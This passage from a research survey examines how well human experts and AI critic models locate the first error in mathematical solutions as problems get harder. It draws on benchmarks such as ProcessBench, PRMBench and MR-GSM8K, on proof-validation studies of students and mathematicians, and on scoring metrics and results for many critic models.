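Solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning can also affect training. Lightman and colleagues trained small outcome reward models on identical solutions with two sets of labels, one from checking final answers and one from their large PRM. The models trained on the PRM's labels were noticeably better at choosing correct solutions, which the researchers attribute to better labels for these flawed solutions. Monte Carlo labelling has a related weakness, because a faulty step gets credit whenever continuations from it still reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) warns that Monte Carlo labels also depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations.

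### Smaller sets of natural errors

Some other benchmarks ask for the first error in easier material. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) released BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five tasks that require no expertise: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic and closing nested brackets. People labelled the first four tasks and a program labelled the brackets. GPT-4, the best checker in the original tests, correctly located the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none in 53% of cases. That result is out of date, because *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reran the benchmark with reasoning models and concluded that they can identify errors in their reasoning.

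Solutions can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning even when the problem isn't hard mathematics. For the logical deduction task in BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues selected 255 solutions with a wrong answer and 45 with the right one. Annotators found a mistake in 294 of the 300, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from flawed reasoning. Such luck is likely when a task has only a few possible answers. The rise in flawed solutions with right answers in ProcessBench may therefore depend on how easily a solver can guess the answer as well as on how hard the problem is.

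Multistep arithmetic shows the opposite mismatch. Again, 255 of the 300 solutions had a wrong answer, but annotators found a mistake in only 238, so at least 17 solutions with wrong answers have no marked error. Some of those answers may be correct but in an unexpected format, because the researchers accepted only exact matches. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions with this mismatch.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, collected 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems, all generated by MetaMath-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They sampled the model in a way that made the mistakes subtle and about half the answers right. Two annotators labelled each solution, recording the position of the first error and the reason for it, and a supervisor settled disagreements. Some problems are reversed GSM8K questions, which give the answer and ask for one of the inputs.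 Solutions to these average 11.3 steps, compared with 7 for the original questions, so solution length can vary widely even with one source dataset and one generator.

MR-GSM8K also labels steps differently from ProcessBench. Zeng and colleagues call a step positive or neutral if the correct answer can still be reached from it, and negative if it departs from the path to that answer. Read literally, this rule would accept a false remark that the solution never uses, while ProcessBench would count the remark as an error. *MR-Ben* (2024) uses the same kind of labels for 5,975 questions across mathematics, the sciences, coding and logic. Its breadth makes it less useful for measuring difficulty, because mathematics and coding questions differ in much more than how hard they are.

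### Injected errors

Another way to obtain labelled errors is to insert them into correct solutions rather than wait for a model to make them. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite PRM800K solutions that annotators had marked as fully correct, so that each contained an error of a chosen type. The benchmark has 6,216 cases in nine classes, eight with errors and one with alternative correct solutions. The error classes include contradictions between steps, missing conditions and false statements that look true. The benchmark also penalises redundant steps, which ProcessBench would accept because a redundant step can be correct.

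Researchers can control the location and type of an injected error, unlike a natural one. They can also put different errors into the same solution, which keeps the problem constant while the error changes. Putting the same type of error into solutions to easy and hard problems would give direct evidence about the effect of difficulty. This would require solutions to hard problems that are known to be correct, and the ProcessBench figures show that a right final answer is poor evidence that the solution is correct.

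Pandit and colleagues object that injected errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. For example, suppose a correct solution says 7 × 8 = 56 and then 56 + 4 = 60. If an editor changes only the first line, to 7 × 8 = 54, the second line still uses 56, and a checker can find the error from the mismatch without multiplying anything. A model that made this mistake itself would probably have continued with 54 + 4 = 58. In PRMBench, an average of more than five steps follow the first error, but only about two steps per solution are faulty in total. This suggests that many edits do not carry through the rest of the solution, although a lenient rule for labelling later steps could produce the same figures.

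Some of the edits may also be wrong. Five volunteers checked 10% of the cases and judged more than 92% of the edits correct. If the unchecked cases are similar, up to about 450 of them have a faulty edit. Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Song and colleagues did not have a group of experts locate the error in each finished solution.

### Comparing the sets

Hard2Verify, which has natural errors by frontier models on olympiad-level problems, completes the comparison.

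| Set | Problems | Generators | Labels | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | High-school competition | One version of GPT-4 | Human; positive, neutral or negative for each step, mostly ending at the first error | 75,000 |
| BIG-Bench Mistake | Simple logic, sorting and arithmetic | PaLM 2 | First error; human, except for the bracket task | 2,186 |
| MR-GSM8K | Grade school, with code and reversed versions | MetaMath-7B | Human; first error and its reason | 2,999 |
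| MR-Ben | Mathematics, sciences, coding and logic | Models that Pandit and colleagues rate as weak | Human; first error and its reason | 5,975 |
| PRMBench | High-school competition | Mostly PRM800K solutions, edited by GPT-4o | Every step, with error type; humans checked 10% | 6,216 |
| ProcessBench | Grade school to olympiad | Twelve open models | Human; first error only | 3,400 |
| Hard2Verify | Olympiad | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | Human; every step | 200 |

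Only ProcessBench covers mathematics from grade school to olympiad level under a single labelling rule, so a comparison across difficulty within one set has to use it. But the models that generated its solutions all date from 2024, and stronger models may make subtler mistakes. Hard2Verify uses stronger models but has no easy problems. If its results were compared with those for GSM8K, the two sets would differ in the models used and the strictness of the labels as well as in the difficulty of the problems.

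## How well people find the error as problems get harder

Besides the labels in ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues report how often the first three experts gave the same answer in each difficulty tier, and how often a fourth or fifth expert was needed. These figures are the closest any benchmark described so far comes to measuring how human performance changes with difficulty.

| Tier | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: five needed | Correct: first three agreed | Correct: five needed |
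|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

Expert agreement falls with each harder tier, for both flawed and correct solutions. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the share of solutions on which the first three experts agreed drops by 18.9 percentage points for flawed solutions and 15.8 for correct ones. Both drops are about five times their standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

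The same figures show how often a single expert's answer matched the final label. A flawed GSM8K solution needed 3.46 answers on average to produce three that agreed, so 87% of answers matched. The share was 79% for flawed Omni-MATH solutions. For correct solutions, it fell from 98% on GSM8K to 92% on Omni-MATH. These shares overstate the experts' accuracy, because their own answers decided the label.

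Experts agree less on flawed solutions partly because they can disagree in more ways. Two experts may both reject a solution but name neighbouring steps, and the published figures don't separate these cases from disputes about whether the solution is wrong at all. When a solution was labelled correct, any expert who disagreed must have named an error that the majority didn't accept. Harder problems therefore led to more disputes about whether an error existed, not just about where it began.

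Solution length explains little of the drop in expert agreement from 95.9% on GSM8K to 80.1% on Omni-MATH. Correct solutions are longer on Omni-MATH, averaging 7.4 steps rather than 5.1, so experts have more steps to dispute. But if they were equally likely to dispute every step, the extra steps would lower agreement only to about 94%.

### Limits of the agreement figures

Three experts can agree on the first wrong step and still be mistaken, especially if they all rely on the same reference solution and overlook the same gap. Careful experts can also disagree when one paragraph announces an invalid plan and the next carries it out, since either paragraph can reasonably be marked as the first error.

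The table also leaves out the most contested solutions. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached agreement, dropping about 1,450 to keep 3,400. That rate is for the whole benchmark, but discards probably rose with difficulty, because the harder tiers needed a fifth expert more often, and a solution is discarded if the fifth expert's answer doesn't produce agreement. If the discard rate was instead the same in every tier, the proportional fall in agreement would not change.

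In that case, the table understates the decline. As a made-up example, suppose the researchers discarded 15% of flawed GSM8K solutions and 40% of flawed Omni-MATH ones. The first three experts would have agreed on 57% of all the flawed GSM8K solutions they read and 29% of the Omni-MATH ones. Agreement would have fallen by about half instead of a little over a quarter.

The number of discarded solutions also suggests that most of the disagreement was over certain solutions. If each expert had an independent 76% chance of naming the right step in any flawed Omni-MATH solution, and wrong answers never coincided, the first three experts would agree on about 48% of the surviving solutions, as they did. But only about 9% of solutions would be discarded for lack of agreement. The actual discard rate for the whole benchmark, including the easy tiers, was three times that. Harder problems may therefore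 produce more solutions with no clear first error, rather than making every solution slightly harder to check.

Finally, the experts had reference solutions, which Zheng and colleagues supplied after annotators reported hesitating over hard problems. This feedback is the evidence that hesitation hurt the labels. Without a comparison of labels made with and without reference solutions, the size of the effect is unknown. It was probably largest on the olympiad-level tiers, since an expert hardly needs a reference solution for a grade-school problem. If so, the experts' performance fell less with difficulty than it would have without the solutions. The solutions also made the task easier than real oversight, where a supervisor checking the answer to a new problem has no reference solution.

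### Students and mathematicians judging short proofs

Mathematics education researchers were studying how people check proofs, which they call proof validation, long before language models could write proofs. They usually ask participants only whether a proof is valid, so their results are closer to acceptance and rejection rates than to location accuracy.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates in a course that introduces proof. Each student judged four short arguments, written by earlier students, for the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Only one of the arguments is a valid proof. At first, 15 of the 32 judgements were correct, eight were wrong and nine were "unsure". Selden and Selden compare this result to chance, but they count every "unsure" as a failure. 65% of the definite judgements were correct.

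By the end of the interviews, 26 of the 32 judgements were correct. The students had by then reread the arguments and could no longer answer "unsure". The interviewer, who also taught their course, never told them whether an argument was a proof, but her questions prompted them to look again. Only two of the eight students had proved the theorem themselves beforehand. Even if those two judged every argument correctly, the other six got at least 18 of their 24 judgements right. With prompting, students could often check proofs of a theorem they had failed to prove.

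One argument begins by assuming that n² is a multiple of 3, then sets n = 3m, which assumes the conclusion. The algebra that follows is correct, so a checker who verified only the algebra would find nothing wrong after that step. Two students rejected this argument at first, fewer than judged any other argument correctly, and seven rejected it by the end. Selden and Selden observe that students mostly noticed local faults, such as bad notation, and missed faults in the structure of an argument.

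Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, varied difficulty by giving eight research mathematicians the same four elementary arguments, followed by up to four harder ones at the level of an advanced undergraduate course in number theory. None of them specialized in number theory. On the elementary arguments, only one mathematician withheld a verdict, because he did not know which theorems the student was allowed to use. On the harder ones, four of 21 readings ended without a decision and a fifth ended with "probably valid".

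The harder arguments also took more work. In 77 cases, a mathematician was unsure of a claim at first and then found a reason to accept it, and 71 of these were in the harder arguments. Those arguments are longer and contain more claims, so the counts don't show how often this happened per step.

Yet all eight mathematicians rejected the one harder argument that was flawed. It was meant to prove that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1. The theorem is true, but the argument includes the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. A counterexample is 21, whose prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. A checker can reject the argument with one small example like this, even if the theorem is hard to prove.

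Testing a claim on examples is much better at exposing a false claim than at confirming a true one. Weber recorded 19 cases in which a mathematician accepted a general claim after looking only at examples, and in two of them a single example was enough. One participant accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even, after working out that 3² + 1 = 10. The claim is true, but the calculation doesn't prove it. Such shortcuts save time but could let through a false claim that fails only in unusual cases.

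Weber's results cannot show how error detection changes with difficulty, because only one of the harder arguments was flawed. The supposed author and the time available also changed with the difficulty. Weber told the mathematicians that students had written the elementary arguments and that the harder ones were the kind a mathematician might submit to a journal. Four of them said they were more inclined to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it. He stopped the harder set after 45 minutes, so five of the eight mathematicians saw only two of its arguments.

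Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, removed the time limit and tested 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates. They used the four elementary arguments, Weber's flawed argument about primes and a new one from calculus. Three of the six contain clear mistakes:

| Flawed argument | Undergraduates who rejected it | Mathematicians who rejected it |
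|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, with faulty odd and even cases | 9 of 18 | 12 of 12 |
| Divisibility by 3, assuming the conclusion | 7 of 18 | 12 of 12 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 12 |

The undergraduates rejected the harder argument slightly more often than the two elementary ones. The difference is small and could be chance, but the results show no decline. Students can also reject an argument without finding the mistake. Weber describes an earlier study in which six of 13 undergraduates rejected a flawed proof in real analysis, but only two of them did so for a legitimate mathematical reason.

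Inglis and Alcock also tracked their participants' eye movements. The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, but the students spent 55% of that time on formulas and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which the researchers interpret as a search for unstated reasons why one line follows from another. This habit should help most with completeness errors, where a reason is missing. If harder solutions leave more reasons unstated, checking them would require more of this back-and-forth reading, which the students did less often.

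### Gaps that some experts accept

On the other three arguments, Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. The arguments were short pieces of undergraduate mathematics, so they were not too hard for the mathematicians. One argument goes from n · n = 3x to "3 divides n" without giving a reason. The step is valid because 3 is prime, but filling the gap amounts to proving the theorem.

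Weber's eight mathematicians all noticed this gap but disagreed about whether it was an error. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said that it depended on what the student's course had already covered. Some of the disagreement in ProcessBench may be of this kind. If so, agreement could fall on olympiad problems because their solutions leave out more, even if experts notice every omission.

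A larger study supports this interpretation. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted the argument did not change their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. If they had overlooked a mistake, more of them should have changed their minds.

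Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. In a seminar talk, the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto (2016) argued that the data do not support so strong a conclusion. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that 94 mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods. Differences in standards seem to matter most for unusual or incomplete arguments, so it would be a mistake to attribute every disagreement between annotators to them.

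Mathematicians also judge the same argument differently depending on who they think wrote it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* found this when nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments that the researchers attributed either to mathematicians or to undergraduates. People may likewise judge the same solution differently if they know that a language model, rather than a colleague, wrote it.

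Machine-written proofs may also have gaps at the steps where readers most need detail. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the referees of First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, noticed many citations for routine steps and less detail for the most difficult ones. A reader who takes the citations as a sign of careful work could check the difficult steps less closely.

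### Errors in published problem sets

There is indirect evidence that experts miss errors in hard mathematics. In a 2026 AI-assisted review, the research organisation Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in *FrontierMath*, its benchmark of difficult problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12.

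Stump and colleagues had a similar experience with their collection of research-level questions, which 49 mathematicians wrote. The contributors had to write a worked solution to each question, and could see one another's questions and the models' answers. This exposed some mistakes, but a later review by language models flagged 16 more potential problems. Contributors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three. During later testing, contributors corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

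People with every reason to get the mathematics right had missed most of these faults. The reviews therefore show that experts can overlook mistakes in hard mathematics, but not that they overlook more as it gets harder. Neither review included easy problems for comparison, and a similar review of grade-school problems might also find errors. In addition, the faults were in questions and answers rather than in the steps of a solution.

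### Designing a direct test

Properly measuring how people's accuracy changes with difficulty would require an experiment that varies difficulty, uses errors in known positions, withholds reference solutions and records time. None of the studies above does all of this. ProcessBench varies difficulty but supplies reference solutions and takes its labels from the experts' own agreement. The validation studies withhold reference solutions but use only a handful of arguments and ask participants to judge each argument as a whole.

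The errors should come from a source other than the participants. Researchers could insert mistakes into solutions that specialists have checked thoroughly, carrying the consequences through the later steps. Each difficulty tier should contain the same types of error, such as a wrong calculation and a missing case, in solutions of similar length. A second set with natural errors would test whether the result holds for real model output. Researchers would need to keep the contested solutions in that set and report them separately, because discarding them would repeat the main weakness of the ProcessBench figures.

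About half the solutions should be correct, and participants should not know who wrote them. The instructions should state which results a solution may use without proof. Otherwise, participants who disagree about what needs proof will seem to differ in skill. Participants would name the first wrong step or report that there is none, and explain their choice, so that rejecting a solution for a bad reason does not count as a success.

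People may stay accurate on harder problems by working longer. The mathematicians in Weber's study had to work out reasons for many more claims in the harder arguments, yet they all caught the flaw. Asking participants for a provisional answer after five, ten and twenty minutes would show whether extra time maintains accuracy. Time matters for supervising models because a supervisor who needs a week to find an error is of little use if the model produces a new solution every minute.

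A study should randomly assign participants to work unaided, with only the final answer, or with a reference solution. If the reference solution helped much more on olympiad problems than on easy ones, that would confirm that it flattened the curve in ProcessBench. Another group could receive reviews from a critic model, some of which confidently misidentify the first wrong step, to test whether people can use such help without simply trusting it.

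The experiment also needs to measure how well the same people solve problems. Some participants could attempt each problem for a fixed time before checking a solution to it. Others could check the solution without attempting the problem first, since an attempt may itself make checking easier. The comparison would show how often people find errors in solutions to problems they have just failed to solve. Selden and Selden's study, which had six students, offers only limited evidence on this.

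Such an experiment would be expensive but possible. It would need about 290 judgements of flawed solutions in each tier to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in location accuracy from 80% to 70% between two tiers, at the usual 5% significance level. With four tiers and as many correct solutions as flawed ones, the total is 2,320 judgements, or 580 hours of expert work at 15 minutes each. Judgements by the same person or of the same solution are not independent, so the real number would be higher, and each extra condition would add to it. Testing only the easiest and hardest tiers would halve the number of judgements but would not show where between them any decline begins.

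## Scoring critic models on easy and hard problems

Critic models are far cheaper to test than mathematicians, and researchers have published ProcessBench scores for many of them. Each score combines a critic's ability to find the error in a flawed solution with its ability to accept a correct one. Either ability can decline as problems get harder, so readers can't learn much about the effect of difficulty from the combined score without separating the two.

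### The location score

For each difficulty tier, Zheng and colleagues calculate three numbers:

- Location accuracy: L = (flawed solutions where the critic names exactly the first wrong step) / (all flawed solutions)
- Acceptance rate: A = (correct solutions where the critic reports no error) / (all correct solutions)
- Location score: 2LA / (L + A), the harmonic mean of L and A

On GSM8K, GPT-4o located 70.0% of the errors and accepted 91.2% of the correct solutions, which gives a score of 79.2.

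A critic that accepts every solution without checking it has L = 0% and A = 100%. An ordinary average would give it 50%, but the harmonic mean is 0. A critic that rejects everything also scores 0. Some real models come close to these extremes. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted every correct GSM8K solution but located only 7.7% of the errors, for a score of 14.3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 44.4% of the errors but accepted only 6.2% of the correct solutions, for a score of 10.9.

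When the two rates are far apart, the lower one largely determines the score. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.3-70B located 28.2% of errors and accepted 90.5% of correct solutions. A one-point increase in the first rate would raise its score by about 1.2 points, but the same increase in the second would raise it by only 0.1. A lenient critic can therefore improve its score by rejecting more solutions, even if many of the extra rejections are wrong.

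Location accuracy also gives a critic zero credit whether it misses an error or names the wrong step, although the consequences differ. A critic that misses the error lets a bad solution through, while one that names the wrong step still warns the user that something is wrong. The rejection rate can be used to separate the two failures. The share of errors missed is 100% minus the rejection rate, and the share misplaced is the rejection rate minus location accuracy.

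### Chance and base rates

A critic that picked at random among the steps and "no error" would be right about 16% of the time on a flawed GSM8K solution of average length (5.3 steps) and about 10% of the time on an OlympiadBench one (8.9 steps). This gap is much smaller for a critic that usually finds the wrong step. If it recognised the wrong step in 60% of flawed solutions and guessed on the rest, its location accuracy would be about 66% on GSM8K and 64% on OlympiadBench. The lower chance of guessing correctly on OlympiadBench therefore explains only a small part of any large drop in accuracy.

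The share of flawed solutions matters more to someone using a critic. Suppose a critic rejects 80% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones, and it checks 1,000 solutions. If 100 are flawed, it accepts 810 correct solutions and 20 flawed ones, so 98% of its "no error" verdicts are right. If 900 are flawed, the same critic, with the same rejection and acceptance rates, accepts 90 correct solutions and 180 flawed ones, so only 33% of those verdicts are right.

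Harder problems usually produce more flawed solutions, so a "no error" verdict is less likely to be right on them even if the critic performs equally well. In ProcessBench, 52% of the GSM8K solutions are flawed, compared with 76% for Omni-MATH. The same invented critic's "no error" verdicts would be right 81% of the time on GSM8K and 59% on Omni-MATH. Its location score would not change, because L and A are each calculated within one group of solutions. Precision and overall accuracy depend on the proportion of flawed solutions, so they are poor measures for comparing tiers.

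### Results from late 2024

Five of the critic models that Zheng and colleagues tested show the range of results:

| Critic | GSM8K: location / acceptance | GSM8K: score | Omni-MATH: location / acceptance | Omni-MATH: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0 / 91.2 | 79.2 | 45.2 / 65.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.8 / 96.9 | 76.2 | 36.6 / 90.9 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5 / 96.9 | 82.9 | 28.2 / 90.5 | 43.0 |
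| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 / 95.3 | 88.0 | 55.7 / 68.0 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 / 97.9 | 93.2 | 74.8 / 91.7 | 82.4 |

All five models did worse on Omni-MATH, but in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B lost 44 points of location accuracy but only 6 points of acceptance, so it still approved correct solutions but no longer found most of the errors. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview lost more than 24 points on both measures and also rejected about a third of the correct solutions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B have almost the same score on Omni-MATH, but GPT-4o would give a user far more false alarms, while Qwen2.5-72B would miss or misplace more errors.

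The decline had exceptions. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview scored slightly higher on Omni-MATH than on OlympiadBench, and one weak model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, had its lowest score on GSM8K. The evidence that Omni-MATH is harder for critic models than OlympiadBench is therefore weaker than the evidence that both are harder than GSM8K.

Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight reviews for each open model, but used a single review for GPT-4o and o1-mini. With one review, written by always choosing the most likely next word, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 70.9 on GSM8K and 34.6 on Omni-MATH, a drop of 36 points instead of the 27 it showed with voting. Its single-review score on Omni-MATH was well below GPT-4o's. Using a single review changed Qwen2.5-72B's score by less than four points on either tier. A published decline therefore depends on how the model was sampled as well as on the model itself.

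### Models from 2025

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, tested newer models on the same four tiers. They also trained a specialised critic, FARE-20B, by fine-tuning OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B on 2.5 million examples of evaluation tasks. The table adds two of the 2024 models for comparison.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Fall, first to last |
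|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 25.7 |
| o1-mini (2024) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 10.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79.3 | 79.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 11.1 |
| FARE-20B | 89.8 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 9.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 89.6 | 87.6 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 83.8 | 87.0 | 80.6 | 77.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 91.4 | 89.5 | 80.6 | 76.9 | 14.5 |

The gap in points between the easy and hard tiers has narrowed since GPT-4o. GPT-5's score falls by 14.5 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, while GPT-4o's fell by 25.7. But GPT-5's distance from a perfect score grows by a factor of 2.7, from 8.6 points to 23.1, compared with a factor of 2.2 for GPT-4o. GPT-5-nano has the smallest fall in the table mainly because it did worse than GPT-5 on the easiest problems.

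Training for evaluation made gpt-oss-20B a much better critic, raising its score by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 11.7 on Omni-MATH, but the gap between the two benchmarks changed little.

Small differences between studies should be treated with caution, because the same model can score differently in each. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 63.2 on GSM8K and 48.2 on Omni-MATH, a drop of 15 points. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.7 and 62.1 for the same model with the standard ProcessBench prompt, a drop of under 8 points. Results for older models were steadier. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues' scores for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are within four points of the 2024 figures in every tier.

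### Missed errors and misplaced errors

Few studies report how often a critic rejects a flawed solution but misplaces the error. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) scores critics in three ways: whether they located the error exactly, whether they located it to within one step, and whether they reported any error at all. Its "F1" is the harmonic mean of precision and recall on correct solutions, so it depends on the share of flawed solutions in the test set. For gpt-oss-120b, this F1 falls from 92.4 on GSM8K to 77.1 on OlympiadBench, while the location score calculated from the same results falls only from about 92 to 83.

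The published accuracy, precision and recall figures also make it possible to reconstruct what happened to the flawed solutions. These are the approximate shares when the critics had no reference answer and Wu and colleagues took a majority vote over eight reviews:

| Critic | GSM8K: located / misplaced / missed | OlympiadBench: located / misplaced / missed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 71% / 14% / 15% | 60% / 31% / 9% |
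| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86% / 11% / 3% | 77% / 21% / 2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 86% / 10% / 4% | 80% / 19% / 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% / 11% / 2% | 81% / 19% / under 1% |

The four critics' location accuracy fell on the harder problems because they more often named the wrong step. None of them missed a larger share of errors. When gpt-oss-120b named the wrong step on OlympiadBench, it was one step away from the labelled one about half the time. Longer solutions have more neighbouring steps to choose from.

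A critic can get a low miss rate by rejecting too many solutions, and these critics did reject correct solutions more often on OlympiadBench. The share of correct solutions accepted fell from 97.9% to 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b and from 97.4% to 91.4% for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Both critics could therefore still tell most flawed solutions from correct ones, but they were less precise about where the error was.

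### How close the benchmark is to its ceiling

Wu and colleagues call ProcessBench saturated because most long-reasoning models now detect that a flawed solution contains an error. That is fair for detection. Scores for locating the exact error are still below the maximum, but much of that gap may come from problems with the labels.

The human agreement figures give a rough estimate of how a single expert would score. If the shares of the expert's answers that matched the final labels are treated as location accuracy and acceptance rate, the expert scores about 92 on GSM8K, 90 on MATH, 87 on OlympiadBench and 85 on Omni-MATH. o1-mini, a model from 2024, is within three points of these estimates in every tier, so by this measure it already agreed with the labels about as often as one of the people who made them.

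A critic could score above this estimate by matching the consensus more often than individual experts do, just as an average of several measurements is steadier than any one of them. The estimate is also biased in the experts' favor, because their own answers decided the labels. But it suggests that part of the remaining gap between tiers comes from the labels, since a single expert's score falls by about 7 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, compared with 10.8 for o1-mini and 14.5 for GPT-5. GSM8K also has only 207 flawed solutions, so a location accuracy near 87% has a standard error of more than two points, which is large enough that the benchmark can hardly rank the best critics there.

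GPT-5 scores lower than o1-mini on both olympiad-level tiers, which is odd because it is a much stronger solver. Different prompts may explain some of this. Xu and colleagues give only combined scores for GPT-5, but the results for gpt-oss-120b suggest another explanation. On OlympiadBench it located about as many errors as o1-mini (81% and 80%) but accepted only 86.3% of the correct solutions, while o1-mini accepted 95.6%. The newer model may be too strict, or it may have found real errors that the experts missed. New experts could check this by rereading the roughly 46 rejected solutions. Until someone does, a lower score on the hard tiers is weak evidence that a newer model is a worse critic.

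A critic can score near the ceiling on ProcessBench without having mastered the task. The benchmark's solutions come from models that did not reason at length, and Wu and colleagues argue that such models make more elementary mistakes. They built OPV-Bench from about 2,200 summarised solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models, in which experts marked the first error. gpt-oss-120b gave exactly the right verdict for 84.7% of ProcessBench solutions but only 57.9% of those in OPV-Bench. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of stronger generators, because most of the solutions sent to the experts were ones on which Wu and colleagues' own verifier gave inconsistent answers, which favours hard cases.

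### Reasoning before the verdict

Models trained to reason at length before answering are generally better critics. Zheng and colleagues tested two Qwen models of the same size, QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not. The reasoning model located a larger share of the errors, by 32 percentage points on both GSM8K and Omni-MATH. Its acceptance rate was almost as high as the other model's on GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH it was 68.0%, against 92.5% for the other model, so some of its gain on hard problems came with a greater tendency to reject solutions.

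DeepSeek's 2025 models show a cleaner improvement. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, located about 15 points more of the errors on GSM8K and about 17 points more on OlympiadBench than DeepSeek-V3-0324 did, while its acceptance rates stayed within a point of V3's. Most of the gain on GSM8K came from missing fewer errors, and most of the gain on OlympiadBench came from placing errors at the right step. The gap in location score between GSM8K and OlympiadBench shrank only a little, from about 10 points to 8.

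Small reasoning models also score higher, but their scores still fall steeply on harder problems. *DeepCritic* reports 71.9 on GSM8K and 46.8 on Omni-MATH for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the same size, scored 36.5 and 27.4 in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Reasoning helped more on GSM8K than on Omni-MATH, so the reasoning model had a wider gap between its two scores.

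Giving a critic the reference answer may partly substitute for longer reasoning. When Wu and colleagues supplied one, DeepSeek-V3-0324's share of exactly right verdicts on OlympiadBench rose from 69.9% to 73.4%, while DeepSeek-R1-0528's stayed at about 82%. This may be because R1-0528, a reasoning model, could already derive the information it needed. But reference answers did not help every weaker critic. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's share fell from 76.4% to 65.8% with them.

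None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning length, because the models also differ in training. A proper test would run one model with several limits on how much it can write before its verdict, and report location accuracy and acceptance separately for each limit and tier.

### Strictness

A longer review is not necessarily more careful. Zhou and colleagues read failed reviews by Qwen3-8B and found that many seemed to justify a verdict the model had already reached. In one case, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. The model repeated the wrong step in its review and approved it without redoing the arithmetic. In other cases, it rejected a correct step because of its wording.

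Zhou and colleagues call a critic's general tendency to accept or reject steps its strictness, and suspected that the model settles on a verdict before it writes about a step. To test this, they looked at the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each position in the text, at the paragraph break just before the review of the faulty step. They started from 500 flawed solutions and sampled 16 reviews of each. They kept the solutions that some reviews approved and others rejected at exactly the right step. The strictness direction is then

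d = (mean hidden state before correct rejections) − (mean hidden state before false acceptances).

Adding a multiple of d to the hidden state at every paragraph break made the critic stricter. A second direction, calculated in the same way from 500 correct solutions, made it more lenient. On the MATH tier of ProcessBench, the critic passed 33.3% fewer flawed solutions as correct at the most effective strict setting, and rejected 56.5% fewer correct solutions at the most effective lenient setting. Its written reviews changed too. For the faulty sum above, the stricter critic redid the calculation and got x + 59.

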